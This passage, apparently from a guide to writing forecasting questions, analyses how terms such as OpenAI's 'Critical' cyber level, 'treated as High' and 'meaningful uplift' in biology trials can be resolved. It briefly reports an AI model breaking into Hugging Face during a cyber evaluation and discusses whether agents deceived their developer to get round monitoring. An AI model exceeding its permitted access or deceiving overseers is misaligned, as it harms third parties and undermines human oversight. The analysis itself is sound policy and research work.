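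The word "can" may be the hardest part of the definition to settle. The definition gives no success rate and no budget, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand expensive attempts might qualify. It also matters which version of the model has to succeed. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, at the strongest settings, because it wants to know what a determined attacker could extract. The public version of Astra has safeguards, and in OpenAI's tests it refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into disallowed cyber work. An outsider who fails to get that version to do such work has learned little about whether the model meets the threshold. Even OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It is therefore much easier for outside testers to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one.

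Because the two conditions are joined by "OR", the Critical designation alone also doesn't show which one a model met. OpenAI's paraphrase matches the first condition, and the company gave no separate verdict on the second, so there was still no official answer on whether an OpenAI model could plan and carry out a whole attack from a brief goal. The July break-in at Hugging Face bears more directly on that ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the model responsible was another unreleased one. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given the model behind the break-in that designation. Outsiders know who the victim was and that the attack succeeded, but to apply the second condition they would also have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was novel.

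### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's public assessment of Astra changed over four weeks. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September it designated the model Critical. Two days later it released the model, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability".

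Four forecasters could have asked about this sequence in slightly different words and received different answers. The table shows what the answer to each question would have been at the end of each day.

| Question | 7 August | 1 September | 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI state that it cannot rule out that a model is Critical in cybersecurity? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will OpenAI state that a model has reached Critical in cybersecurity? | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
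| Will OpenAI release a model that it has designated Critical in cybersecurity? | Not yet | Not yet | Yes, if staged access counts |
| Will an OpenAI model meet either condition in the definition of Critical? | Unclear | Probably yes | Probably yes |

The fourth question is the only fact question, and it can resolve differently from the others near a deadline. Suppose that all four closed on 31 August. The second would resolve no, because OpenAI made its statement the day after. The fourth would probably resolve yes, because most or all of the tests behind that statement must have taken place before it. Astra may even have had the ability in July. A fact question therefore needs a later cut-off for evidence, as the pause rule had, and a declaration question will tend to resolve yes only some time after the model gains the ability.

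Small changes of verb matter too. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that "we have determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". OpenAI had determined only that the capability was possible. But if a question had asked whether OpenAI would "determine" that a model was Critical, a hasty resolver could have seen "determined" and "critical" in that sentence and answered yes two weeks early. The same post dates the determination to 7 August, while the announcement published on 7 August dates it to "last night". A one-day discrepancy rarely matters, but it would for a question that closed on 6 August.

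OpenAI also decides when to make the declaration. Under the framework, automated test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, whose recommendation the company's leadership can accept or reject. The results inform the decision but don't determine it, because it also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so an outsider with every benchmark result still couldn't work out the official level.

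In Astra's case, 25 days passed between the first warning and the designation. OpenAI says it used that time to gather more evidence and run more evaluations, which is plausible. It also strengthened its safeguards and, on 28 August, restarted its largest reinforcement learning run. It then announced on the same day both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Outsiders can't tell whether the evidence or the safeguards determined the date of the designation.

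The date matters because, at Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard. To judge whether OpenAI complied, an outsider would need to know when Astra reached the threshold, when OpenAI settled on the standard, and whether any development took place in between. After its two-week pause, which covered some of Astra's training, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. That work could have been fully compliant if the standard was ready by then, or a breach if it wasn't. When version 2 came out, the blog AI Lab Watch criticized this kind of gap in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It called the new text clearer than the old one but "underspecified", and argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because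 it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

### Treated as High

Companies sometimes apply the safeguards for a level without finding that the model has reached it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In September it still made this distinction, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "the first model we treated as High capability" and saying it had "assessed" the later GPT-5.6 Sol at High.

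OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, describes the practice openly. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence that it has occurred". A model that does badly on a well-designed automated test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that does well may only be good at the test. Confirming the ability can take expert work or a laboratory study. By treating the model as having crossed the threshold, OpenAI avoids having to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model with weaker safeguards while it waits for the result.

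A risk level can even come before any test. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning on the assumption that its new models could reach the High level.

This is sensible as safety policy, but it makes the labels less informative. Someone who used them to chart the growth of hacking ability would overestimate some models by an unknown amount. The labels also depend on the quality of the tests, because a company with poor tests can rule out less and may have to treat a model as High earlier than a company with good ones. Forecasting when OpenAI will first "treat" a model as High therefore partly means forecasting how good its tests will be.

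It is debatable whether OpenAI treated Astra as Critical in August. It raised its security controls to suit "a deployment of these capabilities" and paused internal work that didn't meet them. But it never used the phrase "treating as Critical", and although the framework prescribes a complete halt until Critical safeguards exist, OpenAI didn't announce one. Its actions better fit a separate provision of the framework, under which OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before any formal determination if a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Anyone writing a question about "treating" a model as Critical would therefore need to specify whether it is about OpenAI's words or its safeguards, and which safeguards are enough.

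When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them. It was concerned that the model could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's newer thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which covers known weapons, and CB-2, which covers novel ones with the potential for much greater harm. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

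A reader could easily mistake the first half of that judgement for a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. The two halves are consistent only if CB-2 requires more than significant help to a capable group, and outsiders can't see how much more. Official levels are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI publicised a Critical rating that it merely couldn't rule out, while Anthropic published a negative finding alongside a worrying description. Counting the thresholds crossed would make OpenAI's models look more dangerous even if the two companies had equally worrying evidence.

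A question writer can deal with most of this by listing the phrases that count. The wording "OpenAI states that the model has reached, meets or is at the Critical level" covers the statements of 1 and 3 September. The writer can then exclude "treated as", "may have" and "cannot rule out", or include them if the writer cares more about when the company becomes cautious.

### "Critical" elsewhere

OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta have all used "critical" for the top level of a scale, but they define it differently. Microsoft's 2025 framework has four risk levels and requires further review and safeguards before deployment for models rated high or critical. Meta's 2025 framework defined its levels by outcomes, and a model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. Because of the word "uniquely", the level depends on what else is available,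 so a model might stop being critical if a competitor released a similar one. OpenAI's cyber definition doesn't depend on what else is available.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls all its main thresholds "critical capability levels", so the word "critical" doesn't mark a rank. These are the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A headline that a Google model had "reached a critical capability level" could therefore describe something closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. A question about whether "any leading developer" will report a critical model needs a separate definition for each company, because otherwise the answer will depend mostly on the terms each company uses.

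OpenAI uses two names for the same threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the Critical cyber conditions almost word for word but calls the level "Tier 3". The two documents differ much more on how much harm counts as severe. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance document, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy California's and the EU's rules, uses SB 53's much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The question of whether OpenAI has acknowledged a model that could cause "severe harm" may therefore have different answers under the two documents.

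In California's SB 53, "critical" describes an event. A "critical safety incident" can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

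Astra's designation is none of these, because a model can have an ability without causing an incident. The theft of a model's weights wouldn't count either if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have injured nobody, so the deception clause is probably the relevant one. OpenAI reports that the break-in happened while agents were running a cyber evaluation. Somebody would have to decide whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and whether an evaluation of hacking skill was "designed to" bring out deception. Those questions are no easier than the ones about "hardened" and "novel", but a regulator can demand documents before answering them.

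Statutory definitions can also change, as New York's RAISE Act shows. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A question written in the summer of 2025 about "critical harm under the RAISE Act" would have relied on a text that changed before it took effect.

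### When the framework changes

Companies can revise their frameworks faster than legislatures can amend laws. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, described itself as "a living document". It tracked four categories of risk, each with levels from Low to Critical: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Version 2 kept the name of only one of those categories, cybersecurity. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a lesser list of "research categories" and kept biological and chemical threats as a tracked category. It split model autonomy into three parts and tracked only one of them, AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, arguing that the category did not fit its definition of severe harm and that society as a whole had to address many of the risks. It also removed the Low and Medium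 levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work.

The removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework drew the most attention, and Fortune put it in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Critics objected to the removal, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. His *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quoted the old Critical threshold, which required content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. He did not accept that OpenAI was relieved of its responsibility because society shared the problem.

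When this happened, AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers on AI, had already run a survey of forecasts for 2025, with a question on the risk levels that OpenAI would report by the end of the year. The April changes made any such question harder to settle. A forecast of Medium in cybersecurity could no longer come true, because OpenAI had stopped using that rating. A forecast of High in persuasion couldn't either, however persuasive the models became, because OpenAI had dropped the category. In July, OpenAI also complicated forecasts in the biological category by treating its ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it was.

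A resolver then has no good option. Voiding the question loses the forecasts. Using the last rating before the policy change rewards people who predicted that the rating wouldn't move, even though the policy change is why it didn't. Applying the old definition to new models turns a declaration question into a fact question, which outsiders lack the evidence to settle. The resolver could also look for a successor category, and OpenAI has one for persuasion. Its 2026 governance framework lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks it covers, because that document has to meet legal requirements that the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't. But OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and gives the risk no tiers, so there is still no High or Critical rating to report.

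Version pinning, which means stating the dated edition that a question refers to, is the usual remedy. It works well for fact questions, because the old wording stays available after the company has replaced it. For declaration questions it is only half a solution. A question pinned to version 1 would have kept a clear meaning after April 2025, but OpenAI had stopped issuing ratings under that version. The rule also needs to specify what happens if the company moves on:

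> This question refers to version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. A rating under a later version counts only if OpenAI states that the new level is at least as demanding as Critical in version 2. If OpenAI stops publishing such ratings before the deadline and has not yet rated a model Critical, the question is void.

The last sentence could use "no" instead of "void". Forecasters would then have to account for the chance that OpenAI abolishes the level, which is useful to someone studying company policy but a nuisance to someone studying hacking ability.

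Pinning also matters for questions about commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. A question about whether a model would reach the capabilities named in that promise still made sense, but a question about whether Anthropic would pause as its policy required had lost its original meaning. The evidence can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and its change log lists revisions on 9, 22 and 29 September. One of them corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after OpenAI found that it had set up the test wrongly.

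In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the current version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it would "evolve" the document, without giving a date. Two weeks later, with no update yet released, it designated Astra Critical, apparently still under version 2. The conditions it set out are essentially those of that version, and the September post links the framework's name to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.

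Version 3 does not seem to have arrived by the start of December either. OpenAI was still using "High" and "Critical" when it rated GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new "safety cases" (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. These are substantial changes to how OpenAI makes decisions, but the company didn't present them as version 3. Four outside groups also signed agreements in November to assess OpenAI's work, but thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so they may not produce an independent verdict on capability levels.

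The next version might not keep the present levels. InfoCom reports that under OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits, the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor a model. A model could then face the strictest controls because its reasoning had become hard to follow, regardless of how good it was at hacking. A forecaster who tied "Critical" to its definition in version 2 would still know what the term meant, but OpenAI might no longer rate models that way.

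Even the question of whether the new version has appeared needs a careful rule. A resolver might mistake OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework for a replacement of the *Preparedness Framework* because it is newer and covers many of the same topics, but OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach. The November post could cause the same mistake. A rule that requires a document called "Preparedness Framework" with a date after 18 August 2026 would exclude both, though it would also miss a complete rewrite published under another name.

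## "Meaningful uplift": compared with what

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. The word matters most in thresholds for biological weapons, where the main concern is that a model could help an amateur do work that used to require a trained scientist. "Meaningful uplift" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the situation without the model, known as the counterfactual baseline.

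### How developers word the threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives the wording of the thresholds that six members of this industry body were using in May 2025. All six were variations on the idea that a model crosses the threshold when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to make or use a biological weapon. The table splits each threshold into its parts. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

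| Developer | Whose ability | At what | Compared with | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | "Reliably" producing and deploying a CBRN weapon | Other public research or tools | "Material uplift" |
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | "2023-level online resources" | "Significantly assist" |
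| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Causing a mass casualty event | Not stated | "Substantial increase in ability" |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Complex chemical and biological workflows | Tools currently available | "Sufficient" capabilities to succeed |
| Microsoft (High, known threats) | Someone with, for example, a science or engineering education | Developing and delivering a known CBRN threat | Not stated | "Meaningful uplift" |
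| OpenAI (High) | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |

Some of this wording is out of date. Google issued a new version of its framework in September 2025, and Anthropic has since introduced the thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which is still current.

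Each column leaves a question unanswered. The column on whose ability counts doesn't settle how many people must gain it. AI Lab Watch objected that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Suppose a model turns one novice in 10,000 into a capable weapon-maker and does nothing for the rest. No trial of ordinary size would detect this, but the model would create a thousand capable weapon-makers among ten million people with the right background.

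It is also unclear which task the model must help with. Anthropic's threshold covers obtaining, producing "or" deploying a weapon, so help with a single stage might be enough. Amazon's requires producing "and" deploying one, and the novice must be able to do this "reliably", which presumably excludes one lucky success. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough to overcome practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory or acquiring dangerous materials. A model could therefore greatly improve a novice's written plan while barely changing the chance that the novice ends up with a weapon.

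Of these thresholds, only Anthropic's specifies that the novice has funding and up to a year. The time limit can determine whether a model counts as providing meaningful uplift. If a model shortens a project from eighteen months to ten, the novice needs it to finish within a year, but with unlimited time the novice would have succeeded anyway.

The forum acknowledges that developers still have to use their own judgement about how much help counts as "significant" or its synonyms, and suggests that the industry agree on a meaning. Agreeing on a meaning would not be enough, because the same result can look large or small depending on how it is expressed.

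### Differences, ratios and odds

Researchers have three common ways to compare success rates. They borrow the names from epidemiology, where the outcome is usually an illness, so "risk" here just means the probability of success. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, then:

- risk difference = p₁ − p₀
- risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀
- odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

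If a model raises success from 5% to 15%, the risk difference is 10 percentage points, the risk ratio is 3 and the odds ratio is about 3.4. If another model raises success at an easier task from 60% to 80%, the difference is 20 points, the risk ratio is 1.33 and the odds ratio is 2.67. The first model has the larger effect by either ratio, but the second does by the difference. Among 1,000 people who try, the first produces 100 extra successes and the second 200. The difference is therefore the right measure for estimating how many more people could do harm, while scaling up an estimate of the existing danger requires the risk ratio.

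Odds ratios are close to risk ratios for rare events such as Polymarket disputes, but they are easy to misread when success is more common. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems at a computer, either with several leading AI models or with only the ordinary internet. The abstract describes those with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a risk ratio of roughly 3.5. A resolver asked whether AI makes novices "at least four times as accurate" would therefore answer yes after reading the abstract but no after dividing the percentages.

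Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard measure, the harmful capability uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone

When performance is measured as a success rate, U is the risk ratio. They like it because people without statistical training can understand it and because it has no units, so it can be compared across tasks. If nobody can do the task unaided, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. They treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has enabled someone who previously posed no threat to become one.

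The flag is sensible, but a small trial could trigger it by chance. If each member of a control group has a 30% chance of success, a group of eight will produce no successes about 6% of the time. The claim about comparing tasks is also too strong when performance is a mark out of 100. Suppose novices score 20 alone and 50 with AI, so U is 2.5. If the examiner had given everybody 30 extra marks for an easy opening section, the scores would be 50 and 80 and U would fall to 1.6, although the model would have helped just as much. Several of the uplift figures that AI companies have published are ratios of marks, so they depend on the marking scheme in this way.

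### Old tools and current tools

The baseline can change the answer as much as the formula does. Suppose novices succeed at some task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 12% of the time with the best current public tools, and 15% of the time with a new model. Success with the new model is 3 times as likely as with the 2021 tools, but only 1.25 times as likely as with the current ones. If "meaningful" means at least a doubling, the model crosses the threshold when compared with the 2021 tools but falls well short when compared with current tools.

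The usual argument for measuring against a fixed year is that a moving baseline can hide a large change made in small steps. If each of five successive models makes success 1.25 times as likely as the one before, no single model comes near doubling the success rate, but together they triple it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one of the 16 interviewees, all of whom had run uplift studies, called this a "boiling frog" problem.

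The argument for using current tools as the baseline is that the comparison shows what a release would add. If novices can already reach 12% with a rival's model, withholding the new one prevents only the last three percentage points. A fixed baseline also becomes less informative with time. Once one model has tripled the 2021 success rate, every later model that is at least as good will triple it too, even if it adds nothing to what the public already has. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run and calls the choice of baseline an open question.

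The right baseline seems to depend on the decision. A government deciding whether to strengthen its defences against biological attack needs to know how much easier an attack has become since 2021. A company considering a single release needs to know what that release would change. But if every company reasons this way, the total uplift can rise without any company crossing a threshold. A question writer can avoid choosing by asking about each baseline separately.

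Both kinds of baseline need more detail than the frameworks give. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so OpenAI's 2021 baseline excludes it. Anthropic's "2023-level online resources" might include it, along with the stronger GPT-4, if a chatbot counts as an online resource. Amazon's "publicly available" tools presumably include rival chatbots, but it's less clear whether they include Amazon's own previous model. A fixed year is also hard to recreate. An experimenter can block chatbots, but participants will still see the papers, videos and forum posts added since 2021.

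### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of biological uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off.

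For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks, such as growing cells, that stand in for parts of making a virus. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen. Nobody taught the participants how to use the equipment, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

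The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the risk difference is −1.4 percentage points.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (a risk ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of about 1.8). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was slightly wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and was significant. A rule that doesn't specify whether to count people who dropped out could therefore give either answer on this task.

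Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis, fitting a statistical model that pools the results of all five tasks. It estimates that AI makes success at a "typical" task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any improvement. The raw counts for completing the core tasks slightly favour the control group, but the model gives a ratio of 1.32 because it also uses results from the tasks on which the AI group did better.

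A third analysis divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, so AI seems to have helped people start and get further, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

### One trial, three answers

Suppose three forecasters had agreed to use this trial to decide whether the AI models of mid-2025 gave novices meaningful uplift in laboratory biology. Each could have chosen a different reasonable criterion and reached a different answer.

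| Criterion for meaningful uplift | Result that decides it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly more people complete the core tasks with AI | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | No |
| The central estimate for a typical task is at least 1.25 times | 1.42 times | Yes |
| The true effect on a typical task is at least a doubling | Interval from 0.74 to 2.62 | Cannot tell |

The first criterion follows normal practice in medicine. Holding researchers to an outcome they chose beforehand stops them from searching the data for a flattering one. But a failure to detect uplift counts as a "no" under this criterion, and this trial could easily have missed a large effect. The second uses more of the data, but it relies on an analysis that the researchers designed after the results disappointed them, and on a "typical" task that nobody performed. The third concerns the quantity that matters most for safety,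 but the trial can't settle it.

The outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A forecasting platform that requires positive evidence would resolve the third question as "no". A developer that applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger, as OpenAI has done with its High level, would apply them given the same interval.

None of the criteria would settle whether a particular company had crossed its own threshold. Participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so the trial measured the models' combined effect. Its baseline was the internet of 2025 without chatbots, which matches neither OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools nor the full set of tools available to the public. Anthropic allowed its hypothetical novice up to a year, whereas the trial's participants had about 156 hours.

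After the laboratory work had ended, but before anyone analysing the results knew which group was which, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark reliably. The change was reasonable, but a forecasting question that quoted the original mark would have covered a different outcome from the one in the paper.

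### Why a negative result can mislead

The trial was large for its field but still too small. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Subject experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only about 6% finished in either group, so even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had roughly a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

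Most earlier studies were smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published tests of AI models on harmful tasks. One had eight people in each group, another had ten, and four didn't disclose the number. Small samples may help explain why Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet vary. On the task of drafting a plan to acquire bioweapons, one company document gives an uplift ratio of 2.1, which was significant, and a later one gives 1.5, which was not. The answer to a question with a threshold of 2 would have depended on which document the resolver used.

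People in the control group can also secretly use AI, which improves their results and makes uplift look smaller. One researcher who spoke to Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug. In the laboratory trial, four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI tools for study assistance, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues could track AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule out that participants used chatbots elsewhere.

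Expectations can distort results in the other direction. No convincing placebo for a chatbot exists, so participants know whether they have one, and those who do may try harder because they expect it to help.

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose safer tasks that seem to need the same skills, and the choice of task has a large effect on the results. Participants in the two 2026 studies used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on tasks done at a computer, but made no detectable difference to how many finished the laboratory tasks. Manual skill may explain part of the gap. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a written description. Safeguards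 don't explain the gap, because the safety classifiers were off during the laboratory trial.

Small details of a task can also change the uplift a study measures. On one of the eight sets of computer problems, Zhang's team gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the control group scored 58% while the AI group scored 53%. The team suspects that the model would have helped mainly by finding that paper. A study that tries to set a fair problem can therefore remove most of the uplift by accident.

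A negative result on one task is also weak evidence about others. Researchers have to restrict what participants can attempt, and an attacker could choose a route that nobody tested. The laboratory trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants never had to join the tasks into one project. Paid students are also imperfect substitutes for attackers, because they have different motives from people who intend to kill and probably have less patience.

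It is also unclear how much skill in using AI to assume. On most of the computer problems, the best AI model working alone beat the novices using AI, so the novices were not getting the most out of it. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and people who used the models more were not detectably more likely to succeed at growing cells. A company deciding on a release needs to know what novices will achieve over the next few years as they learn to use AI better, but a trial can only show what they achieve with their present habits.

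### Late and missing results

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February. By then all three companies had released newer models. The researchers had also added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, as each became available. The published figures therefore describe a mixture of models over one summer, and they don't set a limit on what later models can do.

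A model can also change without a new name. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests while the researcher's team was preparing a study, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. If some participants use the model before such a change and others use it after, the study's results mix the effects of two versions.

The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that these interviews covered, for commercial or security reasons. Withholding results is understandable when the details would help an attacker, but outsiders then see a biased selection and can't tell the direction of the bias. A company might hold back an alarming result to avoid informing attackers, or a reassuring one because it has no reason to publish it.

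Published summaries can be almost as hard to use. One interviewee complained that model cards, the documents companies issue with their models, often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the test was a multiple-choice exam or an intensive planning exercise. Of the nine tests that Vaccaro and colleagues list, data are available for only one, an early OpenAI study.

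The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models, was one of three funders of the laboratory trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers report that funders had no authority over the design. They registered their plans in advance and published their code, so outsiders can check this trial much more thoroughly than a paragraph in a company document.

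### Proposals for better trials

Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to have three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a user who failed to draw on a strong one. This condition best suits written and computer tasks, because a model can't do physical laboratory work on its own without robots.

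They also argue that safety studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They say a study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. That threshold makes trials affordable, but it is very high. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a trial needs about 65 people in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 25%, and about 600 to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. With a threshold of 5, the laboratory trial would be fairly clear evidence against meaningful uplift, because both of its main intervals end at 2.62. But many people would consider a tripling of novices' success meaningful.

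When a study finds nothing significant, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a limit chosen in advance. This improves on reporting "no significant difference" because researchers must say how large an effect would be worrying. On its main outcome, the laboratory trial would pass such a test with an upper limit of 3 but fail with a limit of 2. Someone still has to choose the limit, so the test makes the dispute over "meaningful" explicit but doesn't resolve it.

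One proposal for handling substitute tasks is to score each task on features such as complexity, required expertise and time, then calculate how similar a safe task is to a dangerous one. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. In the proposal's worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the safe task is a valid substitute, but the numbers behind this are illustrative assumptions. A more serious problem is that checking the method directly requires measuring uplift on the dangerous task, which the safe task was meant to avoid. Researchers can test the method on pairs of harmless tasks, but they have to assume that it still works when the second task involves a weapon.

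Because trial results arrive late, they propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Analysts would fit a regression to past studies, use it to estimate each new model's uplift, and run a full human trial only as a spot check or when the estimate looked worrying. This would be much faster, but there are few past studies to fit, and they used different tasks and marking schemes. The laboratory trial is also a reason for caution about benchmarks, because its models had done very well on written biology tests.

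The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested more modest fixes. Researchers could share libraries of tasks and agree on standard baselines. Developers could guarantee access to a frozen version of a model for the length of a study, which would keep the treatment constant but make the result more dated by the time it is published. After the study, researchers could offer the control group an "amnesty" in which participants could admit to using AI without penalty, and then exclude those participants' data. Larger prizes would make participants try as hard as a real attacker, but would also give the control group more reason to cheat.

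The interviewees proposed releasing secret results in different amounts of detail to different audiences, with an advisory board to judge what is safe to publish. A regulator could then see the full method while the public saw the main figures. This would help journalists and forecasters less, because they would still have to trust the summary. The interviews have a similar gap, since only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company.

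### A version that outsiders could settle

A question writer can't make these trials better, but can state which trial would count and how to read it:

> Will the first qualifying trial published between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 find that novices with access to a named AI model complete a biology task at least twice as often as novices without it? A qualifying trial assigns people at random, has at least 300 people in each group, and takes place in a physical laboratory. Novices have at most two weeks of laboratory experience. Those without the model may use the internet but no AI chatbots or AI search summaries. The task is the main outcome registered before the trial began. The answer is yes if the risk ratio is at least 2 and the lower end of its 95% interval is above 1, counting everyone assigned to a group, including people who dropped out. If nobody publishes a qualifying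 trial, the question is void.

The rule uses the first trial because each new study would make "any trial" easier to satisfy, even if the models had no effect. With groups of 300, the interval has a slightly over 90% chance of lying above 1 if the model doubles a success rate of 10%, but less than a two-thirds chance if it doubles a rate of 5%. To measure what one release adds, the writer could let the control group use every AI model already available to the public on a stated date.

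The last sentence is the weak point, because a qualifying trial would need about four times as many people as the largest one so far, and the question may well end up void. Lowering the minimum to 75 per group would make an answer more likely, but it would also allow another trial that could miss a doubling more often than it detected one. The question still covers only the average novice, so the answer could be "no" even if a model makes one person in 10,000 dangerous.

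## AI research speed-up: a comparison without a control group

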